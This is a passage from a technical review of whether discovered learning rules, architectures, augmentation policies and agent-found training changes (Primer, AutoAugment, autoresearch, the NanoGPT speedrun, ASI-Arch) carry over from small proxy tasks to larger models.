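In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested Disco103 in small, controlled environments, and its rank varied by task. On a never-resetting version of Catch, a paddle-and-ball game, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN, a standard algorithm, scored 0.77. On a tracking task, Disco103 scored 0.73 and DQN scored 0.96.

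Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN in adapting to a changed task came from the comparison's setup. Luo reversed the effect of the controls in Catch partway through training. After the switch, Disco103's average score was 0.52 higher than DQN's when the two learned from different-sized stores of past experience, but DQN led by 0.09 when the stores were the same size.

Luo's tests gave more support to another strength of Disco103, its ability to handle rewards of different sizes. The rule learned Catch when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo kept resetting the rule's internal memory to zero, it learned only with multipliers between 1 and 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule adjust to small rewards, at least in this game.

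Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, applied Disco103, a learning rule discovered using single agents, to team tasks. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO, a human-designed algorithm for teams, scored 18.5 with its training partner but 3.0 with unfamiliar partners. Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after 131,000 steps, but Disco103 was ahead after a million. The two systems also differ in network width and in how they store experience, so the learning rule may not explain the whole difference in performance.

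Luo worked on both studies, and neither repeated the large benchmark comparisons. The two studies suggest that Disco103 is a usable general-purpose rule, but not that it is better than human-designed rules everywhere.

### Does variety in the discovery tasks buy generality?

DiscoRL is the best evidence that varied meta-training helps learned rules work on unfamiliar tasks. VeLO's failures are consistent with this, since they occurred at model sizes, run lengths and kinds of task that were rare or absent in its meta-training. Randomly rescaling weights during meta-training adds artificial variety, which also helps. Removing this step from a simplified Celo2 raised the loss on a language model with 30 million weights from 3.812 to 4.417.

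Celo2 was meta-trained on only four similar image tasks, far less varied than VeLO's, yet it did better than VeLO on large language models and Atari games. Limiting what the network controls can evidently replace much of the variety in meta-training tasks. In the same tests, Celo2's loss was 3.961 without output normalization. The comparison favored Celo2, because Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates per task and reported the best, while VeLO sets its own step sizes. Meta-training a normalized optimizer on tasks as varied as VeLO's would show how much variety still adds. Huang and colleagues expect larger meta-training to help but lacked the compute to try it.

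### Does a formula transfer better than a network?

Lion, which is a formula, works on models with billions of weights, while VeLO does not. This may not be because Lion is a formula, since the two also differ in their search methods, their proxy tasks and whether the user sets the learning rate. Formulas can also fail to transfer, as the Turbulent activation function did.

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) directly compares a trained network, a second network or formula fitted to imitate it, and algorithms proposed by a language model. It generally recommends using the language model, whose proposals people can read, if the search starts from a good algorithm and the user can tune hyperparameters. It also suggests training a second network of the same size to imitate the first, which may improve generalization but doesn't make the rule easier to read.

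Simplicity may matter more than readability, because a small network, like a short formula, is less able to overfit. Celo2's network has eight units per layer. Versions with 16 or 32 did slightly worse on the language model, and a version with four did worse still.

Readability does make a rule easier to study and improve. People could simplify Lion by deleting lines, whereas Luo had to reset and transplant Disco103's memory to learn what it did. Researchers can also use a network to find a formula. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), researchers trained a network as part of a reinforcement learning rule, studied its behavior and wrote a formula from what they learned. They reported state-of-the-art results with it on simulated robots.

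## Did discovered architectures and data augmentation policies hold up?

Architectures found on small images also worked well on large ones, but according to later tests, most of the progress came from the search spaces and training recipes that people had designed. Discovered augmentation policies also transferred, but a method with only two settings, tuned directly on the target task, classified ImageNet images as well or better. Large language models still use one component from the searches for better Transformers, an activation function called squared ReLU.

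### NASNet

Most image networks of the 2010s consisted of convolutions, which slide a small filter across a picture. Zoph and colleagues wanted a design to work at any image size, so they searched for two small modules, called cells, and chose by hand the order in which a network repeats them. A normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, and a reduction cell halves both.

Each cell has five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs from earlier outputs, an operation for each input, and a way to combine the results. The 13 available operations include convolutions of several shapes and pooling, which takes the average or maximum of nearby values. The controller makes 50 choices in total for the two cells.

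Zoph and colleagues trained 20,000 candidates on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data each, in small networks with few copies of each cell. They then fully trained the top 250 to find the best, NASNet-A. For ImageNet, they stacked more copies of the cells, adjusted their width and trained all the weights from scratch, so only the cells' structure carried over. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, with billions of multiply-add operations per image in brackets.

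| NASNet-A | Comparable hand-designed network |
|---|---|
| 74.0% (0.56) | ShuffleNet, 70.9% (0.52) |
| 78.6% (2.35) | Inception-v2, 74.8% (1.94) |
| 80.8% (4.93) | Inception-ResNet-v2, 80.1% (13.2) |
| 82.7% (23.8) | SENet, 82.7% (42.3) |

The largest NASNet-A beat the best published hand-designed network by 1.2 percentage points. It only tied with SENet, which was unpublished at the time, but used 44% less arithmetic.

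NASNet-A's advantage was less clear on CIFAR-10, the dataset used to find the architecture, than on ImageNet. With cutout, a hand-designed augmentation that blanks out a random square of each training image, NASNet-A had an error rate of 2.40%, against 2.56% for Shake-Shake, a hand-designed network of similar size. Without cutout, NASNet-A was slightly worse (2.97% against 2.86%).

Other networks soon overtook NASNet. AmoebaNet-C, found by evolutionary search, reached 83.1% in 2018, and EfficientNet-B7, which also came out of architecture search, reached 84.0% in 2019. When Chen and colleagues tested Lion in 2023, they worked mainly with vision Transformers, which people had designed.

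### How much did the search contribute?

In NASNet's search space, the controller's best architecture was more than a percentage point better than the best random one after 20 passes through the data. Later researchers tested newer methods against random baselines and found smaller differences.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) studied DARTS, a method that needs much less compute. DARTS trains all the candidate operations together and keeps the ones with the highest learned weights. Li and Talwalkar ran a random search over the same search space, training one set of weights shared by all architectures and switching to a new random architecture at every step. They then used the shared weights to score thousands of random architectures and retrained the best from scratch.

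On CIFAR-10, random search had an average error of 2.85%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS. On Penn Treebank, a small language dataset, random search reached a perplexity of 55.5, compared with 55.7 for DARTS. The original DARTS paper had reported much worse figures for random search (3.29% and 59.4), but it tried only 24 random architectures on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Penn Treebank.

However, random search did not reliably match DARTS. Five more runs on CIFAR-10 gave errors between 2.86% and 3.00%, and a second run on Penn Treebank gave a perplexity of 56.5. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 architecture search papers from leading conferences since 2018 and found that none supplied all the code, random seeds and documentation needed for exact reproduction.

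Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, separated the search from everything around it. They took eight search methods and five image datasets. For each pair, they trained eight architectures that the method had found and eight drawn at random from the same search space, all with the method's own training recipe. They then calculated

relative improvement = 100 · (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

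The results ranged from −3.4% to +2.9%. Seven of the eight methods beat random sampling on CIFAR-10, the dataset their developers had tuned them on. On the other four datasets, the searched architectures did worse than random ones in 12 of 32 comparisons. Only one method, PDARTS, beat random sampling on all five datasets.

The training recipe affected accuracy more than architecture search did. Yang and colleagues trained random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 with a plain recipe and with several elaborate ones, which added stronger augmentation, longer training and wider layers. The difference between the worst and best recipes was more than 3 percentage points, while the largest gain from any search on that dataset was 0.69 points. When they trained 214 random architectures with one standard recipe, accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, which left little room for search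 to improve it. Even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered average accuracy by only 0.18 points, which suggests that the overall structure of the cells matters more than the operations inside them.

When candidates are this close together, a low-compute proxy ranks them badly. Li and Talwalkar trained four architectures from separate DARTS runs for 100 passes through the data and then for 600. The best architecture after 100 passes was the worst after 600. Yang and colleagues compared rankings of 32 architectures using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.54 between rankings from networks with different numbers of cells. They took this as evidence that depth changes the ranking, but tau was only 0.48 between two runs of the same networks with different random seeds, so noise could explain much of the change.

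These experiments show that a searched architecture's high score is weak evidence that the search helped, unless random architectures trained the same way score clearly worse. They used different search spaces and methods from NASNet's, so they do not establish that NASNet's own gain came mainly from its training recipe.

### AutoAugment

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, used a reinforcement learning controller to choose how to augment training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colors. A policy in their search space has five sub-policies, and the training program picks one at random for each image. Each sub-policy applies two operations in sequence, and each operation has its own probability and strength. With 16 operations, 11 probabilities and 10 strengths, there are

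(16 · 11 · 10)¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 · 10³²

possible policies.

The search scored each policy by training a small network on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. It tried about 15,000 policies and combined the best five into the final policy. A separate search for ImageNet used 6,000 images from 120 of the 1,000 classes and took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

The augmentation policies transferred well. On the full CIFAR-10, AutoAugment cut the error of a large network, PyramidNet, from 2.3% with cutout to 1.5%. On a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, the same network had an error of 4.4% with AutoAugment and 7.7% without it, so the gain did not come from reusing the old test images. The policy found on ImageNet also lowered the error on five smaller datasets of flowers, pets, cars, aircraft and everyday objects. The error on the flowers, for example, fell from 6.7% to 4.6%.

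Policies transferred less well between very different kinds of images. The CIFAR-10 policy mostly changed colors, while the policy for photographs of house numbers often inverted the colors or slanted the image. The CIFAR-10 policy helped slightly on house numbers, but less than the policy made for them.

On ImageNet, AutoAugment added 1.3 percentage points to the accuracy of ResNet-50 and 1.5 to that of ResNet-200, but only 0.4 to that of AmoebaNet-C, the strongest of the three models.

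In this case, the search did better than chance. On one CIFAR-10 network, the discovered policy gave an error of 2.6%, while 20 random policies averaged 3.1%, the same as cutout alone. Most of the benefit depended on the probabilities and strengths the search chose for each operation, since randomizing them while keeping the discovered operations gave an error of 3.0%.

### RandAugment and the strength of augmentation

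A year later, much the same group questioned in *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) whether a small proxy task could find the right values. They ran two experiments on CIFAR-10. They applied one random operation to each training image and varied its strength on a scale from 0 to 30, averaging the results over 20 random starting points.

In the first experiment, they trained networks of seven widths on 45,000 images. The best augmentation strength rose steadily with width. In the second, they trained one wide network on eight different numbers of images. The best strength rose with the number of images, even though augmentation helped more when there were few (by up to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for larger sets). This rise is surprising, because small datasets usually need more protection against overfitting. They suggest that strong distortions obscure the useful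 information when there are few images.

AutoAugment's proxy used a small network and few images. Both choices favor weak augmentation, so the two errors add up when a developer applies the policy to a large network and a full dataset. (In the *AutoAugment* paper, Cubuk and colleagues had reported that the number of images did not seem to affect the policies much, so network size may be the more important of the two.)

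RandAugment doesn't need a proxy task because it has only two numbers to set, so a developer can try a few values on the target task. It applies N operations to each image, choosing each with equal probability from a list of 14, and gives all of them the same strength M. On CIFAR-100, the best settings were N = 1 and M = 2 for a narrow network, and N = 2 and M = 14 for one five times as wide.

The table compares the two methods. The first four rows give accuracy in percent, and the last two give average precision on COCO, a benchmark for detecting objects in images.

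| Task and network | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.1 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| COCO, ResNet-101 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.1 |
| COCO, ResNet-200 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 41.9 |

RandAugment and AutoAugment tied on ResNet-50, and RandAugment led by 0.6 points on the larger EfficientNets. This fits the idea that AutoAugment's policy was too weak for large models. AutoAugment was slightly ahead on COCO, where it could use extra operations designed for objects within an image. But its search there took about 15,000 GPU-hours, while Cubuk and colleagues tried only six settings of RandAugment.

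RandAugment kept 13 of AutoAugment's 16 operations and none of its learned probabilities. The part of AutoAugment that lasted was therefore mostly its human-written list of operations.

### The Evolved Transformer and a common test

The Evolved Transformer (2019) came from an evolutionary search that started with copies of the original Transformer. Narang and colleagues retested it, along with dozens of other modifications, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They built every variant in one codebase and roughly matched its number of weights or amount of computation to a baseline with 223 million weights.

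Each variant first learned to fill in missing stretches of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE, on XSum (summarizing news articles) and on WebQuestions (answering factual questions from memory). In a separate experiment, they trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. They used the same hyperparameters for nearly all variants, reasoning that a useful change should not need special tuning.

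The table gives results for the variants that came wholly or partly from a search. Higher is better for every metric except loss.

| Variant | Loss | SuperGLUE | XSum | WebQuestions | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with ReLU | 1.838 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| Swish | 1.847 | 73.8 | 17.7 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 73.7 | 10.8 | 24.1 | 26.6 |

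Only SwiGLU, which has a hand-designed gate, improved on the baseline in every column. The Evolved Transformer had a higher loss than the baseline, ran about 12% fewer training steps per second and scored far lower on XSum, a summarization task. It beat the baseline on SuperGLUE and WebQuestions, so its low XSum score may partly reflect unsuitable fine-tuning settings.

Most of the changes that helped were small, added weights or computation, or had originated in the same codebase. To check whether they had implemented the changes that didn't help incorrectly, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They tried tuning only one variant, the Universal Transformer. Only 2 of 25 configurations improved on its first result, and neither matched the baseline.

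### Primer

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), which has the same first author as the Evolved Transformer paper, used a search with simpler building blocks. It evolved the program that defines a Transformer layer, using operations as basic as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Most random programs of this kind fail, and 78% of those as long as a Transformer could not train for more than five minutes. The search therefore started from copies of the Transformer.

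The search used a proxy task of predicting the next word in a collection of short texts, with models of about 35 million weights. It looked for the lowest perplexity after 24 hours of training on one TPU V2 chip. Because the limit was on time rather than steps, a slower layer could win only if the model learned enough extra per step to make up for the lost speed. The search stopped weak candidates early, which let it test about 25,000 programs at an average of 1.1 hours each.

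The winner differed from the Transformer in many ways. So and colleagues tested the changes one at a time in two codebases.

| Change | Result of further tests |
|---|---|
| Squared ReLU in the feed-forward layer | Reliable gain |
| Short convolutions in attention | Reliable gain |
| Much wider feed-forward layers | Large gain at 35 million weights, smaller in larger models |
| Normalization after the feed-forward layer instead of before it | Gain in some cases |
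| A new normalization formula | Gain in some cases |
| Shared weights for queries and keys | Usually harmful |
| Learned scaling of the attention weights | Works only for texts of fixed length |
| Multiplying some values by −1.12 | No effect |

A single winning program contained some changes that transferred, some that suited only small models and some that did nothing. David So and colleagues recommended the first two for general use.

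Squared ReLU, max(0, x)², equals x · max(0, x), which is what a gated layer with ReLU computes if its two branches share weights. It may therefore provide some of the benefit of a gate without a third weight matrix. Researchers had studied such functions before, but So and colleagues believed they were the first to show that one helps in Transformers.

The other change affects attention, the part of a Transformer that moves information between tokens. Attention compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much of each token's value to use. Primer first mixes each number in the queries, keys and values with the corresponding numbers from the two preceding tokens:

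q′(t) = a · q(t) + b · q(t − 1) + c · q(t − 2)

where t is the token's position and the network learns a, b and c.

### Primer's savings at larger scale

On the search task, Primer was at least 1.7 times as fast as the original Transformer, in two codebases and on two kinds of chip. With 110 million weights and on two larger text collections, it was at least 1.8 times as fast. The largest reported speedup, 4.2 times, came from models with 537 million weights. The table gives the TPU V3 hours that each design needed to reach two levels of perplexity. The "strengthened" Transformer includes SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalization.

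| Perplexity | Original T5 Transformer | Strengthened Transformer | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | Not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

Most of the 4.2-fold speedup comes from the strengthened Transformer, which was already 3.4 times as fast as the original. Primer was 1.2 times as fast as the strengthened version at the first level and 2.0 times as fast at the second. The speedup depends so much on the target because perplexity falls very slowly late in training, and the baseline uses a lot of compute for its last small improvements. So and colleagues point out that training the baseline longer than necessary could exaggerate such figures, which is why they copied a published training setup.

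The reported savings in hours also grew with scale, but only because the compute budget did. The speedup was roughly constant when the best model size was chosen for each budget, between 23 and 385 million weights.

At 1.9 billion weights, Primer matched a Transformer with GELU using a third of the compute. Trained with that much compute, Primer did better on 5 of 27 language tasks, worse on 1 and about the same on 21. The GELU Transformer had no gate, so the comparison doesn't show how much Primer would gain over a SwiGLU model of that size. Primer had no advantage over the strengthened Transformer when both were trained to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

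### Squared ReLU in current models

Some large models now use squared ReLU. According to *Training nGPT* (2026), the Nemotron-3 architecture uses it. *iFairy* (2025) describes a language model that stores each weight in two bits. The model uses squared ReLU because the function outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, as ReLU does, but its slope doesn't change suddenly.

Squared ReLU did better than SwiGLU in tests by So and colleagues, but more recent results are mixed. Zhao and colleagues compared the two in models with 1.2 billion weights and the same training recipe. Squared ReLU averaged 48.8% on 12 language tests and SwiGLU averaged 48.3%. The difference was 2.4 times the standard deviation between baseline runs, but it was not significant after correction for the 19 variants they tested.

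*Training nGPT* reports the opposite result for nGPT, a Transformer variant that normalizes its weights and internal values. SwiGLU was up to 5% slower per step but reached a loss about 1% lower, which the paper estimates is equivalent to a net reduction of 15% to 20% in training time. The gap widened as training compute increased, so nGPT's developers recommend SwiGLU. The best choice may depend on the rest of the architecture, and Zhao and colleagues' test was too small to show a trend with scale.

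Zhao and colleagues did not test Primer's convolutions. But HybridNorm, the promising variant that failed to train at 3 billion weights, is a hand-designed change that moves normalization to after the feed-forward layer, as Primer does.

Squared ReLU has a stability problem because squaring makes large values much larger. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) found that squared ReLU amplified extreme values in the early layers of small language models. Capping the function's output at 50 removed these extreme values without loss of quality, but capping it at 15 made the models worse.

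## Do changes found by AI agents on small language models carry over to larger ones?

Several changes that AI agents found on small language models have carried over to larger ones, at least over modest increases in size. About 20 changes that an agent found on a 12-layer model also made a 24-layer model train faster. Attention designs from two agent searches still beat their baselines at 1.3 billion parameters, although some gains shrank and some designs trained more slowly. The changes that helped language models most in the past became more valuable as compute grew. A search on small models could easily miss such changes.

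### Autoresearch

The searches for Lion and Primer altered programs at random. An AI agent can instead read the training code, choose what to try and learn from earlier results. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early OpenAI employee, published a small program for this purpose. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, lets the agent edit only one file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. A separate file, which the agent must leave alone, prepares the data and measures the result. The agent repeats four steps:

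1. It changes the training file.
2. It trains the model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. It measures the validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better.
4. It keeps the change if the score improved and discards it otherwise.

The loop gets through about 12 experiments an hour.

Karpathy ran a private version on nanochat, a project for training small chat models at low cost. Its leaderboard records how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's largest language model of 2019. Models are compared on CORE, a combined score from 22 language tests. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The search used a 12-layer model. When Karpathy applied the changes together to a 24-layer model, the time to match GPT-2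 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*.

The gain is unlikely to be noise. Seven runs of the previous recipe averaged a CORE score of 0.257, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Five runs of the new one averaged 0.269, even though they trained for less time. The validation loss, a less noisy measure, was almost the same as before (0.7181 against 0.7185). Most of the time saved came from needing less text, since Karpathy cut the training tokens per weight from 9.5 to 8.7. The higher CORE score also suggests that the agent had not just fitted its changes to the validation text, which it had used hundreds of times.

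gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* lists the main kinds of change:

- a scaling factor for QK-norm, a step that gives attention's queries and keys a fixed length
- regularization of the value embeddings, extra vectors that feed token information into attention
- a different range for attention layers that look only at nearby tokens
- new averaging constants for AdamW
- a new weight decay schedule
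- different starting weights

These are mostly adjustments to existing parts. Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was a rediscovery of AutoML, the older practice of automating model design and tuning. Karpathy replied that a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from its experiments is far more powerful than earlier architecture search. The first round looks closer to AutoML.

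In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, the NanoGPT speedrun, and the time fell further, to 1.65 hours. This time, some of the useful changes were new code, including a "smear" gate, which mixes a little of the previous token into each token. People had already invented this gate for the speedrun, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes. The trained speedrun model added about 7% of the previous token on average.

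### What the larger run tested

In *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), depth is the only size setting, and the program sets the width and the amount of training text from it. If doubling the depth also doubles the width, the layers have about eight times as many weights. The amount of text grows in proportion, so training takes about 64 times as much compute. The larger run still needed only about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, far fewer than commercial models need.

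Karpathy applied all 20 changes at once, so the result doesn't show that each one carried over. A few may have had no effect at depth 24, or even made the model worse, as happened with parts of the winning program in the search for Primer.

nanochat's own history includes a setting that did not carry over. Karpathy had tuned the batch size at depth 12 and settled on about 0.5 million tokens. A model with 26 layers did better with 1 million, and this change helped cut the record from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. Karpathy then wrote a rule that calculates the batch size from the depth. nanochat now accepts a change only if it works at every depth, which should exclude many improvements that suit one size.

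The public version of autoresearch has no such rule, and its five-minute limit makes results depend on the hardware. A model trains on more text in five minutes on a faster GPU, so a larger model or a different learning rate may work better there. Karpathy notes that the loop finds the best model for one's own platform and that results from different machines are not comparable. A short limit also favors changes that help early in training, but an early leader can finish behind, as the optimizer retests showed.

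An agent may not notice when its earlier conclusions stop applying. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first tuned an image network with 5.8 million weights on CIFAR-10 and then one with 22 million on CIFAR-100. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the first phase and raised it by 0.77 in the second. Label smoothing, which trains a network to make slightly less confident predictions, also went from harmful to helpful. The agent kept its old settings until a person prompted it to recheck them. The dataset changed along with the network, so size may not have caused the reversals.

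The agent's contribution to nanochat was also modest compared with the gain from changing the training data. Its first 20 changes saved 13 minutes, while switching to a dataset suggested by a human contributor saved 44 minutes.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It started from a model with 124 million weights, and entrants must reach a fixed validation loss on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training roughly 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest made it 1.6 times faster.

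Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person:

| Record | Agent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Faster distributed training and gated skip connections |
| 60 | Locus | A kernel that combines several steps of the loss calculation |
| 69 | Aster | Better memory access in a kernel |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and short texts first |

Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. The agents' contributions were real but fairly shallow, and none compares with Muon, which came from the third record. But most of the recent human records were small too, and four examples are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

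The contest lists only successes, so it is unclear how many failed attempts or how much compute each one took, or how much the human partners contributed. The relevant ideas may also have been in the language models' training data. A change that saves time at 124 million weights may not help at 100 billion. Muon did carry over to very large models, but this is only weak evidence that the other 76 records would.

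The contest reached 82 records by April 2026. In later experiments, six language models each started from record 78 and had up to five days and up to $10,000 for model and GPU costs. Careful retiming showed a gain of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5. The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when retimed, so their loops had kept results that were due to chance.

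The contest's maintainer reviewed the two newer models' changes and thought about 70% were good enough to accept. But most were adjustments to settings, which the maintainer considered less useful for other models. One rejected change stopped updating part of the network when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which depends on knowing exactly where training will end.

Newer models have come closer to human results. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, worked for 8.7 days and reached the target in 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The published percentages imply that the starting point was about 3,290 steps and the human record about 2,600.

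An earlier Claude run listed by Prime Intellect reached 2,930 steps by combining versions of Muon and SOAP with many tuned constants, including a learning rate of 0.0375 and a schedule of 3,050 steps. The combination might help a larger model, but the constants would probably need retuning. The contest scores only the small model, so an agent has no reason to test this on a larger one.

### New attention designs at 1.3 billion weights

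Two agent searches have tested new architectures on larger models. Both looked for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead stores the past in a matrix S of fixed size. In a design called DeltaNet, each token supplies a key k and a value v, and the model updates the matrix by

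S_new = S + β · (v − S · k) · kᵀ

S · k is the value the matrix currently predicts for the key, so the update corrects the prediction error. β sets the size of the correction.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose changes to DeltaNet, write the code and analyze the results. They gave it summaries of about 100 research papers. Each design's fitness score is the average of its improvement in loss, its improvement on language tests and a rating from another language model. The search took about 10,000 GPU-hours, and larger tests followed.

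| Stage | Weights | Training tokens | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 passed |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 beat DeltaNet |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | All 5 beat DeltaNet on average |

Xu and colleagues call the 105 designs state of the art. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same search, makes the weaker claim that they surpassed DeltaNet. The verification runs were short, using about three tokens per weight when the usual guideline is 20.

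In the final evaluation, the best of the five designs averaged 52.0% on 14 language tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, a human-designed rival. The five designs averaged 0.77 percentage points above DeltaNet on the eight tests that the search had used and 0.29 points above it on six new ones. Xu and colleagues take the lead on the new tests as evidence that the gains did not come from overfitting to the search's tests. But that lead was less than half as large, and differences this small may be noise. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.6 points below the original, mostly because of a 6.6-point drop on one test.

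Perplexity gives clearer evidence of a gain. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the five designs scored between 15.8 and 16.7, compared with 17.0 for DeltaNet.

In speed tests at 1.3 billion weights, the new designs processed 18% to 32% fewer training tokens per second than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues trained all the models on the same number of tokens. In the time the new designs needed, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have removed much of their lead. The search stopped a training run for slowness only if it was less than half as fast as the baseline. Primer's search avoided this problem by giving every candidate the same training time.

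Some of the ideas also worked in other kinds of model. ASI-Arch drew rules from what its best designs had in common and applied them to three other architectures with 340 million weights. The selected variants improved average scores by 2.05 points for GLA, which resembles DeltaNet, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. Few of the ideas were entirely new. A language model attributed 49% of the components in the 105 designs to the research papers, 45% to the system's own experiments and 7% to original thinking.

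Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, controlled compute and training speed more tightly. They gave 16 agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, profiles from different scientific fields and asked them to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a later relative of DeltaNet. Every candidate received the same training compute, so a design that needed more arithmetic trained on less text. The researchers also rejected designs whose training steps took at least 20% longer than the baseline's.

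The best of 63 candidates, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector b to the memory, so the prediction for a key k becomes, in simplified form, S · k + b. The model updates b first and then uses the matrix S to correct the remaining error. The table compares this design with its baseline at the model size used in the search and at nearly nine times that size.

| Test | Baseline, 150 million | New design, 150 million | Baseline, 1.3 billion | New design, 1.3 billion |
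|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding planted facts in long texts | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Retrieving facts from real texts | – | – | 32.52% | 33.41% |

The new design was ahead on every test at the larger size, but some of its gains shrank. Its perplexity advantage fell from 3.1% to 1.9% on WikiText and from 4.4% to 1.6% on LAMBADA. Its lead in finding planted facts fell from 4.0 points to 0.4. During the search, the design had gained 21 points on a simpler measure of the same ability.

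A search that optimizes a single score can also neglect other abilities. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with perplexity as the only goal, the best design lowered LAMBADA perplexity to 46.40, but it was 1.4 points worse than the baseline at common-sense reasoning and only 0.9 points better at finding planted facts. They point out that autoresearch also relies on a single language modeling score. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) raises a similar concern about choosing architectures for coding agents by their performance on general text. It instead measures how well small models predict the commands and edits that such agents write.

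### Gains that grow with compute

A change that looks unhelpful in a small model may be valuable in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain from an innovation as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new one needs C/f(C) to reach the same loss.

Suppose that loss, measured above the lowest possible value, falls as a·C^(−α) under the old method and as b·C^(−γ) under the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

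f(C) = (a/b)^(1/γ) · C^(1 − α/γ)

If the exponents α and γ are the same, the gain is constant. If γ is larger, the gain grows with compute. For example, if 1 − α/γ is 0.25, then 10,000 times as much compute makes the gain ten times as large. In this example, a keep-or-discard loop on the proxy task would reject an innovation that needs 25% more compute than the old method on that task (f = 0.8), even though it would need only an eighth as much on the target task (f = 8).

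To look for such effects, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, of similar sizes. Removing four improvements made to Transformers since 2017, including new activation functions and normalization, barely changed the exponent. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Together with the switch from LSTMs, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain on small models, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

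The switch from LSTMs to Transformers behaved differently. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times over LSTMs:

| Source | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
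| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |

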